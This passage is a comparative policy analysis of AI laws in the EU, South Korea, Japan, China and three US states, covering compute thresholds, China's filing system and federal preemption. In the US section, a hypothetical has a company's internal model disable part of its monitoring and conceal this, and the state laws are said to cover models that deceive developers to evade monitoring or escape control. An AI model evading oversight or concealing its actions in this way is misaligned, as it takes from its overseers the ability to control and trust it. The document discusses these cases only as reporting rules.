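South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, five months after the EU published its AI Act, and the Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025.

| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Yes | None | None |
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring | "High-risk", with assessment before sale | "High-impact", with risk management, explanation and human oversight | No special category |
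| Most powerful models | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Safety duties from 10²⁶ operations, if other conditions are also met | No threshold |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | 30 million won, about $20,000 | None |

The Korean list of high-impact uses overlaps heavily with the European one and includes energy supply, medical devices, hiring and loans. Both laws require labels on some AI-generated content, and both require foreign providers to have a local representative, though Korea requires this only of larger providers. The European law came first and was well publicised, so Korea probably copied some of it. Some of the overlap could also have arisen independently, because hospitals and banks are obvious places where a faulty algorithm could seriously harm people.

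The computing threshold is better evidence of what South Korea borrowed, because the number is arbitrary. South Korea chose a threshold ten times higher than the European one, matching the figure American officials had used in 2023. Korean officials seem to have combined the European idea of sorting uses by risk with the American threshold, and to have set fines too low to matter much to Google or Samsung. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

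An assessment of the AI Act's influence on other countries needs to include those whose laws differ from it, such as Japan. Japanese legislators had the finished AI Act available but wrote a law close to its opposite, which promotes AI and relies on guidance and voluntary cooperation. Japan had adjusted its privacy rules to receive European data, but the AI Act offers no equivalent reward, since a country that passes a similar AI law gains no easier access to the EU market.

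### Whether developers apply the Code outside Europe

A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. If the Code leads it to test before release whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, users in Canada benefit too. In that sense the safety chapter applies worldwide by default, at least to companies that signed it. Most leading American developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

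It is much harder to show that the Code changed what these companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. The Code's drafters built on such documents, so a company that follows the Code's safety chapter may largely be continuing its earlier practice. California now also has a law on large AI developers, so a framework published in 2026 could be a response to that law or to the Code.

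According to the second part of the University of Turku article, the EU is using the "Brussels effect", the spread of its rules abroad, to get multinational companies to adopt its baseline, but the article names no company that has done so. Good evidence would be a test or safeguard that a developer introduced because of the Code and kept for customers outside the EU. Companies' reports to the AI Office might contain such evidence, but they are largely confidential.

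Firms can also treat the EU as a separate market. In 2024 Meta withheld the licence for its image-reading Llama models from companies and individuals based in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. The dispute was mostly about data protection, but it shows that a developer can offer a model to the rest of the world without first satisfying EU regulators.

### The forecast of 2022

The best-known prediction on this subject comes from *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. They tentatively argued that parts of the coming EU regime would spread abroad, because companies would find it cheaper to build one compliant product for all markets and because other governments would copy the law. They thought the first effect was especially likely for high-risk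 systems from large American technology companies.

Four years later, this central prediction is untested because the high-risk duties do not yet apply even in Europe. The forecast that governments would copy the law has been moderately accurate: South Korea fits it in part, and Vietnam's law of December 2025 also sorts AI systems by risk. Siegmann and Anderljung were writing about a proposal without a chapter on general-purpose models, so they could hardly have foreseen that the EU's rules for these models would take effect first. Their reasoning about the cost of separate products applies well to such models, since training a second one for Europe would be very expensive. But it applies only to the duties that shape the model itself, because a company can write a training summary or report an incident for one regulator without doing so for any other.

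### Whether delay costs Europe its lead

The argument against the postponement is that companies and governments build around whatever is available first. Anthropic and Microsoft already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001. By the time the full set of European standards exists, many firms will have organised their management, auditing and software around the international standard, and will press for European rules that resemble it. Governments elsewhere looking for a model will find that South Korea's duties for sensitive uses came into force almost two years before the EU's. They may also decide to avoid a law that the EU itself postponed days before the deadline.

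Defenders of the delay reply that a poor standard would be worse than a late one. Once the Commission cites a text, standards bodies across Europe copy it, auditors train on it, and companies that have paid for compliance resist changes. Its mistakes also spread abroad if other countries adopt it. Defenders argue that a delay before that point does less harm, and that the EU gave up little influence over high-risk systems because nobody knew how to meet the duties it postponed.

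The reply is the stronger argument in principle, but it depends on using the extra time to improve the drafts. A month before the Commission proposed the delay, CEN and CENELEC adopted their emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Now that companies have until December 2027, there is little reason to skip a vote or to save the public's comments for a second edition.

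## China's Interim Measures for generative AI

China has had binding rules for public chatbots since 15 August 2023, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Seven government bodies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services.

The Measures are interim only in title, with no expiry or review date and no clause on what should replace them. The CAC added "interim" to the title in the three months after the April 2023 draft, when it also softened the rules.

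### How the final text narrowed the draft

According to *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), the law firm Han Kun's marked-up comparison of the draft and final texts, the draft covered anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China. The final version covers only the service itself and exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A bank whose staff summarise documents with a model is therefore outside the Measures until it puts the model into its customer app. In *平衡与发展*, three of the firm's lawyers, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), wrote that the change greatly reduced the burden on developers at the research stage and eased the worries of companies that wanted to use AI internally.

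PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) points out that the regulator also dropped the draft's fines and its power to end a service permanently. Providers can still be fined, however, because officials must first apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can only issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the problem, then suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

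### What the Measures require

Article 9 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the English text from AGORA, makes a provider responsible for its model's output as if it had produced the content itself. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", keep out material such as content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image, and take steps against discrimination. When a provider finds illegal output, it must stop and remove it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report the matter to the authorities.

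Providers must get training data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. They need a person's consent or another legal basis to use personal information. They must also work to make the data more accurate and diverse.

Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

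### From application to filing

Suppose a company in Chengdu has trained its own model and wants to offer it as a chatbot that plans holidays. The steps it would take are based on the Measures, the regulator's notices and GB/T 45654, a national standard that supports the filing system.

The company first has to decide whether Article 17 applies. The Measures do not define "public opinion properties", and a travel planner hardly seems to have any. But users can ask a chatbot about anything, so a cautious company would submit an application.

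The company then assesses its training data. Under the standard, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), it must sample each source before collecting from it and reject any source where more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 per cent. The manual check is probably more informative, because the software check may use the same kinds of keyword lists and classifiers as the filtering and so tend to miss the same things.

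The company must also test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all of them. The test uses the model's raw output, before any separate filter removes bad answers. Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that declines to discuss politics at all would do badly on it.

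The company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the filing is complete once the national CAC has accepted it. If the company had built its chatbot on someone else's filed model, it would only have had to register with the local office. Either way, it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number once the service is running. It should also update its keyword list at least weekly and its test questions at least monthly, and reassess the model after an important update.

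By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator did not publish refusals or waiting times, so the totals do not show how hard it is to complete the process.

In practice, filing seems closer to approval than to submitting a form, although Article 17 does not state that it must happen before launch. Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes it in the university's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) as a "review-and-filing method" that comes before deployment.

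### How provisional rules hardened

China imposed its duties first and worked out the details afterwards, whereas the EU postponed its high-risk duties to wait for standards. The national committee on cybersecurity standards published a technical document on safety requirements in February 2024, six months after the Measures took effect. This document became the basis for GB/T 45654, which the standards authorities issued in April 2025 and which took effect that November.

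The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not mandatory, but a company that wants a filing number has a strong reason to follow it because it was written to support filing. The drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that officials can enforce the strictest parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release new models so often.

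Labelling rules developed in a similar way. China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and similar media, in 2022, and the Interim Measures referred providers to them. Separate labelling measures and supporting national standards followed in 2025, according to the law professor Zhang Linghan's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry visible or embedded identifiers, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). By September 2026, a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and led to action against over 49,000 accounts. Those figures also cover false information, impersonation and violent or vulgar material, so they are a poor measure of how many people left off a label.

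Because the penalties in the Measures come from other laws, legislators can make them harsher without amending the Measures. They have since amended the Cybersecurity Law, which now also includes a general article on AI; the amendments took effect in January 2026. In July 2026 the regulator published a new draft of the main regulation on internet services, which dates from 2000, and explained that it had adapted the text to the amended law (Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026)).

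That draft would give some of the interim duties a firmer legal basis because it is an administrative regulation, which ranks above measures issued by ministries. Its new section on AI services includes a duty to label generated content, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). The draft would also require a security assessment for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, as CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports. Comments closed on 2 August.

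The regulator has extended filing to new products. Seven services that run on mobile phones had completed it by July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. Three more followed in September and October, along with a service that imitates human companionship. Separate rules for companion services took effect on 15 July. They repeat the labelling duty and require providers to remind users that they are not talking to a person. These rules are also titled "interim measures", according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

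The 2023 Measures were still in force on 20 November 2026, when the CAC was filing services under them by their original title and mentioned no revision. China had no national AI statute that month, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a basic and comprehensive statute. Wang said the government would first sum up its experience of governing AI, which suggests that the filing system will survive in some form. Over a thousand services have already gone through it, and their developers have built the word lists and test questions it requires.

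### What could travel abroad

The standard divides its 31 risks into five groups. It recommends at least this many test questions and keywords for each risk:

| Group | Number of risks | Questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 20 | No minimum |
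| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | No minimum |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | No minimum |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 400 concern socialist core values. Few governments would sign an international text that required companies to prevent calls for the overthrow of the socialist system. The socialist core values category also includes terrorism and pornography, which many countries restrict, though these countries disagree about exactly what to prohibit.

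Another country could use the same testing method with a different list, replacing the first group with its own prohibitions and keeping the minimum number of questions, the pass mark and the check for excessive refusals. A question bank and a pass mark in a later international standard would therefore be weak evidence of Chinese influence. The same 31 risks would be strong evidence, especially if a Chinese delegation had submitted the list to ISO or to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications.

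Countries can agree on labelling even more easily, because a hidden mark in an image file is useful whatever speech they allow. The European Commission proposed in 2021 that users disclose deepfakes. China issued its rules in 2022, before the EU adopted the labelling duties in its AI Act, so the dates do not support a claim that Europe copied China. In automated driving, international rule-making influenced China, which based its national regulation on a UN draft.

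Chinese content rules may also reach foreign users because many Chinese developers release their models for anyone to download. Since the 90 per cent pass mark applies to raw output, a developer has to build much of the required behaviour into the model. A user in Kenya who downloads it gets that behaviour too, unless the developer releases a different version abroad. This would spread the rule's effects even if no other government adopted it.

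Article 6 of the Measures encourages participation in drawing up international rules on generative AI, and China has actively proposed them. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing based on risk levels and for managing AI by category and grade, an approach that also appears in Article 3 of the Measures. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution China sponsored, but it was about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Neither the initiative nor the resolution obliges other governments to adopt anything like the filing system.

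China now also has an organisation through which it could promote its methods. Governments signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. It is too early to tell whether the members will want common technical rules, or whose rules they would adopt.

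Yao doubts that countries will copy any one power's AI rules wholesale, the way many copied the GDPR. In the Fudan University interview, Yao also predicts that Chinese companies abroad will face different local rules and may need separate training data for each market. If so, they will adapt to foreign rules more than they spread Chinese ones.

### Flexibility or discretion

Zhang reads the word "interim" as a sign of openness to change, which leaves room for a fuller law once the technology matures, and argues that China does better with small, fast rules aimed at problems that have already appeared than with a single comprehensive plan. Zhang's name and university both appear on the national standard's list of drafters, so Zhang is not a neutral observer. Yao similarly argues for "moving fast in small steps" and cites the EU's trouble with its high-risk rules as a warning, but thinks it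 worth discussing whether the filing method needs reform.

A more critical reading is that provisional, loosely worded rules leave companies unsure what is required and let officials decide. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* describes China's AI rules as meant partly to strengthen the Communist Party's control over information. It also quotes the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who argues that Chinese local officials have room to experiment while central leaders control which experiments spread. The 2026 campaign varied somewhat by city, with officials in Beijing telling platforms to upgrade their content review systems and those in Shanghai pushing for internal audits.

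Wu's main argument, that technology companies are a third regulatory force alongside central and local government, complicates the critical reading. The list of companies that helped draft the national standard supports his view. If the rules are uncertain, a firm that helps write the tests can cope better than a start-up that first sees them when they are published.

The case for flexibility is strongest for 2023, when the regulator added the word "interim" and narrowed the rules at the same time, and weaker for the years since. Despite its experience with more than a thousand filings, the CAC has not amended Article 17 to define which services need one, and has put the detail into other documents. These make testing more predictable, since a company can count its questions and calculate its pass rate, but they clarify the political limits less. The standard repeats the ban on harming the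 "national image" almost word for word, and it directs companies to mix Chinese and foreign training data "reasonably" without giving a proportion.

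## United States: a temporary computing threshold and the state laws on frontier models

China has kept its interim measures in force, whereas the United States has revoked its first rule on the most powerful AI models. President Biden signed the rule in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. But three states have since passed laws based on the rule's computing threshold, which officials were supposed to replace.

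### A placeholder in an executive order

*Executive Order 14110* used the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to make companies report on models that might threaten security. A company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans and how it protected the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful.

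The order left the commerce secretary to define which models were covered and to update the definition regularly. Until then, companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A separate provision, on foreigners who rent American computers to train models, also used 10²⁶ operations as its test until the secretary chose a better one.

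In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), before the department had finished the rule.

Eight months later the number became law in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose one whose training took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in the order. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeat it. The shared phrase suggests copying, because legislators who might independently choose a round number like 10²⁶ would be unlikely to all add "integer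 or", which the EU's definition lacks. The wording probably passed from the order to the state laws through an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which used the order's number in 2024 while the order was still in force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written it, then wrote SB 53.

The states left out the lower threshold for biological data, and their laws cover only models with broad training data and general output. A specialised model for designing viruses is therefore outside all three laws, however much computing was used to train it, even though help with biological weapons is among the first dangers they list.

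The threshold also has more uses in state law than it had in the order, where it determined who had to report to the government. It now also determines who must publish safety plans and, in California and Illinois, who must protect whistleblowers. The use of the 250-gram drone limit, originally meant only for registration, expanded in a similar way.

### What 10²⁶ operations means

The threshold measures the total arithmetic done in training, and not how fast the computers are. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, is a convenient example because the company published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that makes

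6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the American one.

Someone who doesn't know the size of a model can instead estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and the training time. Meta used up to 16,000 chips, each doing roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, reaching 10²⁶ operations would have taken about 181 days.

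The state laws also count the computing used for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. If Meta had added 7 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning to that model, the total would have passed the threshold. Obligations can begin before a model reaches the threshold, because a company counts as a frontier developer once it has started training and intends to use that much computing.

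Training computation was a reasonable stand-in for capability in 2023, when developers improved models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. For several reasons, it will probably work less well over time. For example, if better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with only 1.25 × 10²⁵. The laws would not cover the new model but would cover a less efficient one that was no more capable.

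Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model gains some of the large one's ability, but the state definitions do not mention the computing that produced the answers. New York's original text covered some distilled models, but the amended version dropped them. The laws also do not count the computing a model uses after release, although many models now do better on hard problems when given more time to work.

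California's legislators recognized part of this problem, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. But a company can calculate its training computation before it starts, and an outsider can roughly check the figure, whereas tests of dangerous capabilities come later and are easier to dispute. These are decent reasons to use computation to decide who must run the tests, but not to assume that every model below the threshold is safe.

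### Three laws with nearly one text

New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before California did, but the final version came later. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original article with one that closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Illinois followed in July with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled in significant part on the other two.

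| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Same, but not academic research at the state's universities | Same as California |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers, from 2028 |
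| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million, in the version the state Senate passed |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except for the framework and audit |

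All three define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

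A company writes its own safety framework, which must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's weights. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, much as American companies under Safe Harbor were accountable for breaking their own privacy promises, but none of the laws sets a maximum level of risk. This arrangement lets safety practices develop without a new statute, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little.

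The reporting duty is narrow. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights as such only if it results in death or injury. It must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

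The Illinois audit is the largest addition. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's transparency rules and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

### How the laws make room for other rules

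None of the three laws has an expiry date or is labelled interim. But they include several provisions that let later rules take precedence, and most of these favour federal rules over international ones.

Each law requires the framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. A company could probably satisfy this by explaining which standards it uses and why it ignores the rest. The laws have no equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity, so following an ISO standard gives a company no legal protection.

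The equivalence clauses are more useful. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated document no longer has to report incidents separately to the state. New York has the same arrangement but requires copies of the reports. Illinois accepts a federal document only if it also requires equivalent independent audits and addresses catastrophic risk equivalently. Following such a document satisfies the whole Illinois act, including its framework and audit duties, whereas in California and New York it satisfies only the duty to report incidents.

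Because the federal documents a state can designate include guidance, a state could make a voluntary federal scheme binding on the companies that choose it. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document and then fails to do so breaks state law.

Only California requires officials to review the law's definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the meaning of "frontier model" and related terms. It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and align with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes. It must also favour definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, which will tend to keep a computing threshold in place even if a better measure of danger exists. The legislature must pass any change. In New York and Illinois, officials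 must include any recommended changes in yearly reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

SB 53 also includes an exception for cases where federal law preempts it, but this adds little because a valid federal law would displace it anyway. The same section stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, although the state does not want Congress to impose a similar restriction on states.

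### If a new reporting rule appeared

Suppose a San Francisco company with revenue of $2 billion discovers, in February 2027, that a model it uses internally has disabled part of its monitoring and concealed this. The model was not being tested at the time, and the company's engineers conclude that the incident materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The company has 15 days to tell California, and 72 hours to tell the authorities in New York and Illinois if the model also operates there. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the company has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

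If a federal agency had already issued a rule with a 48-hour deadline, the company would have to obey it, but its state duties would not change until a state designated the rule. After that, the company could declare in California and New York that it was relying on the federal rule, report to the federal government within 48 hours, and send New York a copy at the same time. Illinois would still require its own report unless the federal rule also required audits.

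The company might prefer not to make the declaration in California. Making it would save the company one report, which it could otherwise copy from the federal one and send within 15 days, but missing the 48-hour deadline would then violate state law as well as federal law.

An international rule would change less than a federal one, because the states' equivalence clauses apply only to federal documents. If governments agreed on a common reporting form and a 72-hour deadline, the company could mention the agreement in its framework but would still have to report to each state. The quickest solution would be for a federal agency to adopt the international rule as guidance. The states could then designate that guidance as equivalent without waiting for Congress.

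A separate Illinois bill from February 2026 would let a developer with a suitable safety protocol comply by agreeing to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. SB 315 has no such clause.

### The dispute over preemption

Congress could override all these laws, and its members have tried repeatedly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, Republican lawmakers circulated similar language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). After this also failed, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The Markup expected the order to affect California most because it had passed more of these laws than any other state (*State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025).

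The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed each of the administration's moves since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to the headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but its claim about agencies is too broad, since an agency's regulations can override state law if Congress has given it that power. The administration has not offered a binding rule to replace the state laws. Its June 2026 order on frontier models sets up a voluntary scheme and cannot be used to create mandatory licensing, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

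Two drafts in Congress would have replaced state rules with federal ones. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House proposal to preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected almost at once (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

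By early December 2026 neither draft had become law, and all three state laws stood. The Congress elected in November may want stricter rules. But in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill could face a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

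One argument for a single federal rule is that a developer trains a model once and sells it nationwide, so Californian legislators regulate products for Texans, who cannot vote them out. The federal government also has the weapons experts and classified intelligence needed to judge the worst risks, which a state emergency office mostly lacks. The complaint about conflicting state rules is weaker for frontier models than for other uses of AI, because the three state laws are so similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they form a de facto national standard. A company can comply with all three by meeting the shortest deadline and the strictest audit rule.

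Supporters of state laws answer that the practical alternative has been no binding rule. When he signed SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but were unwilling, according to Capitol News Illinois. States can also try different methods and compare the results. However, the states' three laws are nearly identical because of copying, which weakens the complaint about conflicting rules but also leaves little to compare. The laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines and in the Illinois audit, and nobody will know how well the audit works before 2028.

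A federal law that set a minimum and let states add to it would keep most of the benefits of both federal and state rules. Developers would presumably resist it because they would still have to follow state rules as well as the federal one. The House draft instead proposes a three-year ban on state legislation, which would itself be an interim rule. By the time the ban ended, companies would have organised their audits and reporting around the federal system and would have good reason to ask Congress to extend it.

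### Whether anyone else has copied the states

There is clear evidence of copying between the states. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York's text repeats some of California's legislative findings almost word for word. The evidence of copying beyond the states is much weaker.

Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the House draft would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. State law probably influenced this, since SB 53 was already in force and Obernolte represents a California district. But the term is weak evidence of that influence, because AI companies used it in their own safety policies before any state did. The audits are also weak evidence, because Illinois had not yet enacted its audit rule when the House draft appeared,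 and California's vetoed 2024 bill had already proposed yearly audits. A federal bill that used the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion, or their odd phrase "theft by false pretense", would be much stronger evidence of state influence.

South Korea's threshold matches the states' figure, but that figure appeared first in federal policy. The EU's Code of Practice has more in common with SB 53, but it was published two months before Newsom signed the law, so the EU cannot have copied the finished text. California may have borrowed from the Code, though both texts also drew on AI companies' own safety frameworks, which SB 53's findings describe as an established industry practice. So far, the American provision most likely to have spread abroad is the temporary threshold in the revoked federal order.

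## Why some early rules lasted and others were replaced

In the five older cases, part of the early national rule usually survived once there was an international one, but the whole rule rarely did. The table below counts EU law as international, except for modified crops, where the European Community had one of the two rival systems.

| Case | Early national rule | First international rule | Years between | What happened to the national rule | What persisted |
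|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles | Germany, 2021 | EU, 2022; UN, 2026 | 1; 5 | Left in place so far | A procedure: official approval of each operating area |
| Small drones | France and the United States, 2012 | EU, 2019 | 7 | European permits replaced; weight limit carried over | A number: the 250 grams of 2015 |
| Recombinant DNA | United States, 1976 | Community recommendation, 1982 | 6 | Copied abroad; left in place at home | A concept: containment that matches the risk |
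| Modified crops | United States, 1986; European Community, 1990 | Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | 14; 10 | Both left in place | A procedure: in Europe, consent before release |
| Personal data | Sweden, 1973 | OECD guidelines, 1980 | 7 | Permits replaced; principles carried over, from several early laws | An institution: the supervisory authority |

The number of years between a national rule and the later international standard explains little about why some early rules lasted. The shortest and longest gaps both ended with national rules left in place, while drones and personal data, with gaps of seven years each, had mixed results. Political scientists have offered several better explanations, but most concern whose rules spread rather than which parts of a rule survive.

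### Weak agreements that harden

Rabitz argues that governments first adopt guidelines and declarations for a new technology because they can't yet agree on binding rules. A few countries own most of the technology and want freedom to use it, the others want protection or a share, and nobody understands the risks well. Agreement becomes easier as the technology spreads and its risks are better understood. By then, however, firms and officials have organized their work around the guidelines, so governments make the existing content binding instead of choosing something better. If Rabitz is right, international rules should start out non-binding and become binding later with much the same substance.

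Automated driving fits this pattern well, because the UN regulations of 2026 grew out of earlier guidelines. Data protection fits only in part. Later texts made the OECD's voluntary principles binding, but they also added an independent supervisory authority, an idea that came from national laws. Recombinant DNA fits even less well, because the European Community passed specific laws four years after the OECD had found no scientific basis for them.

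The Cartagena Protocol, which covers genetically modified crops, is evidence against the claim that early agreements are weak. Governments adopted it only about three years after American agencies had finished reviewing MON 810 maize, yet it was binding, required advance consent and included a clause on precaution. Exporters and importers disagreed much as Rabitz would expect, but this kept most of the main exporters out of the treaty more than it weakened the text.

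Rabitz's own test case is nuclear power, a useful outside check because it is older and far more expensive to change than anything in the table. The International Atomic Energy Agency issued non-binding safety standards in 1978. Governments adopted two conventions within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, one on giving notice of accidents and one on helping afterwards, and a Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. According to the legal scholars Rabitz cites, these treaties largely turned existing non-binding provisions into binding ones. The 1994 convention has weak rules on reporting and review, and its provisions on unsafe reactors are vague. The substance of the rules apparently stayed much the same even after Chernobyl, which suggests that something was keeping it from changing.

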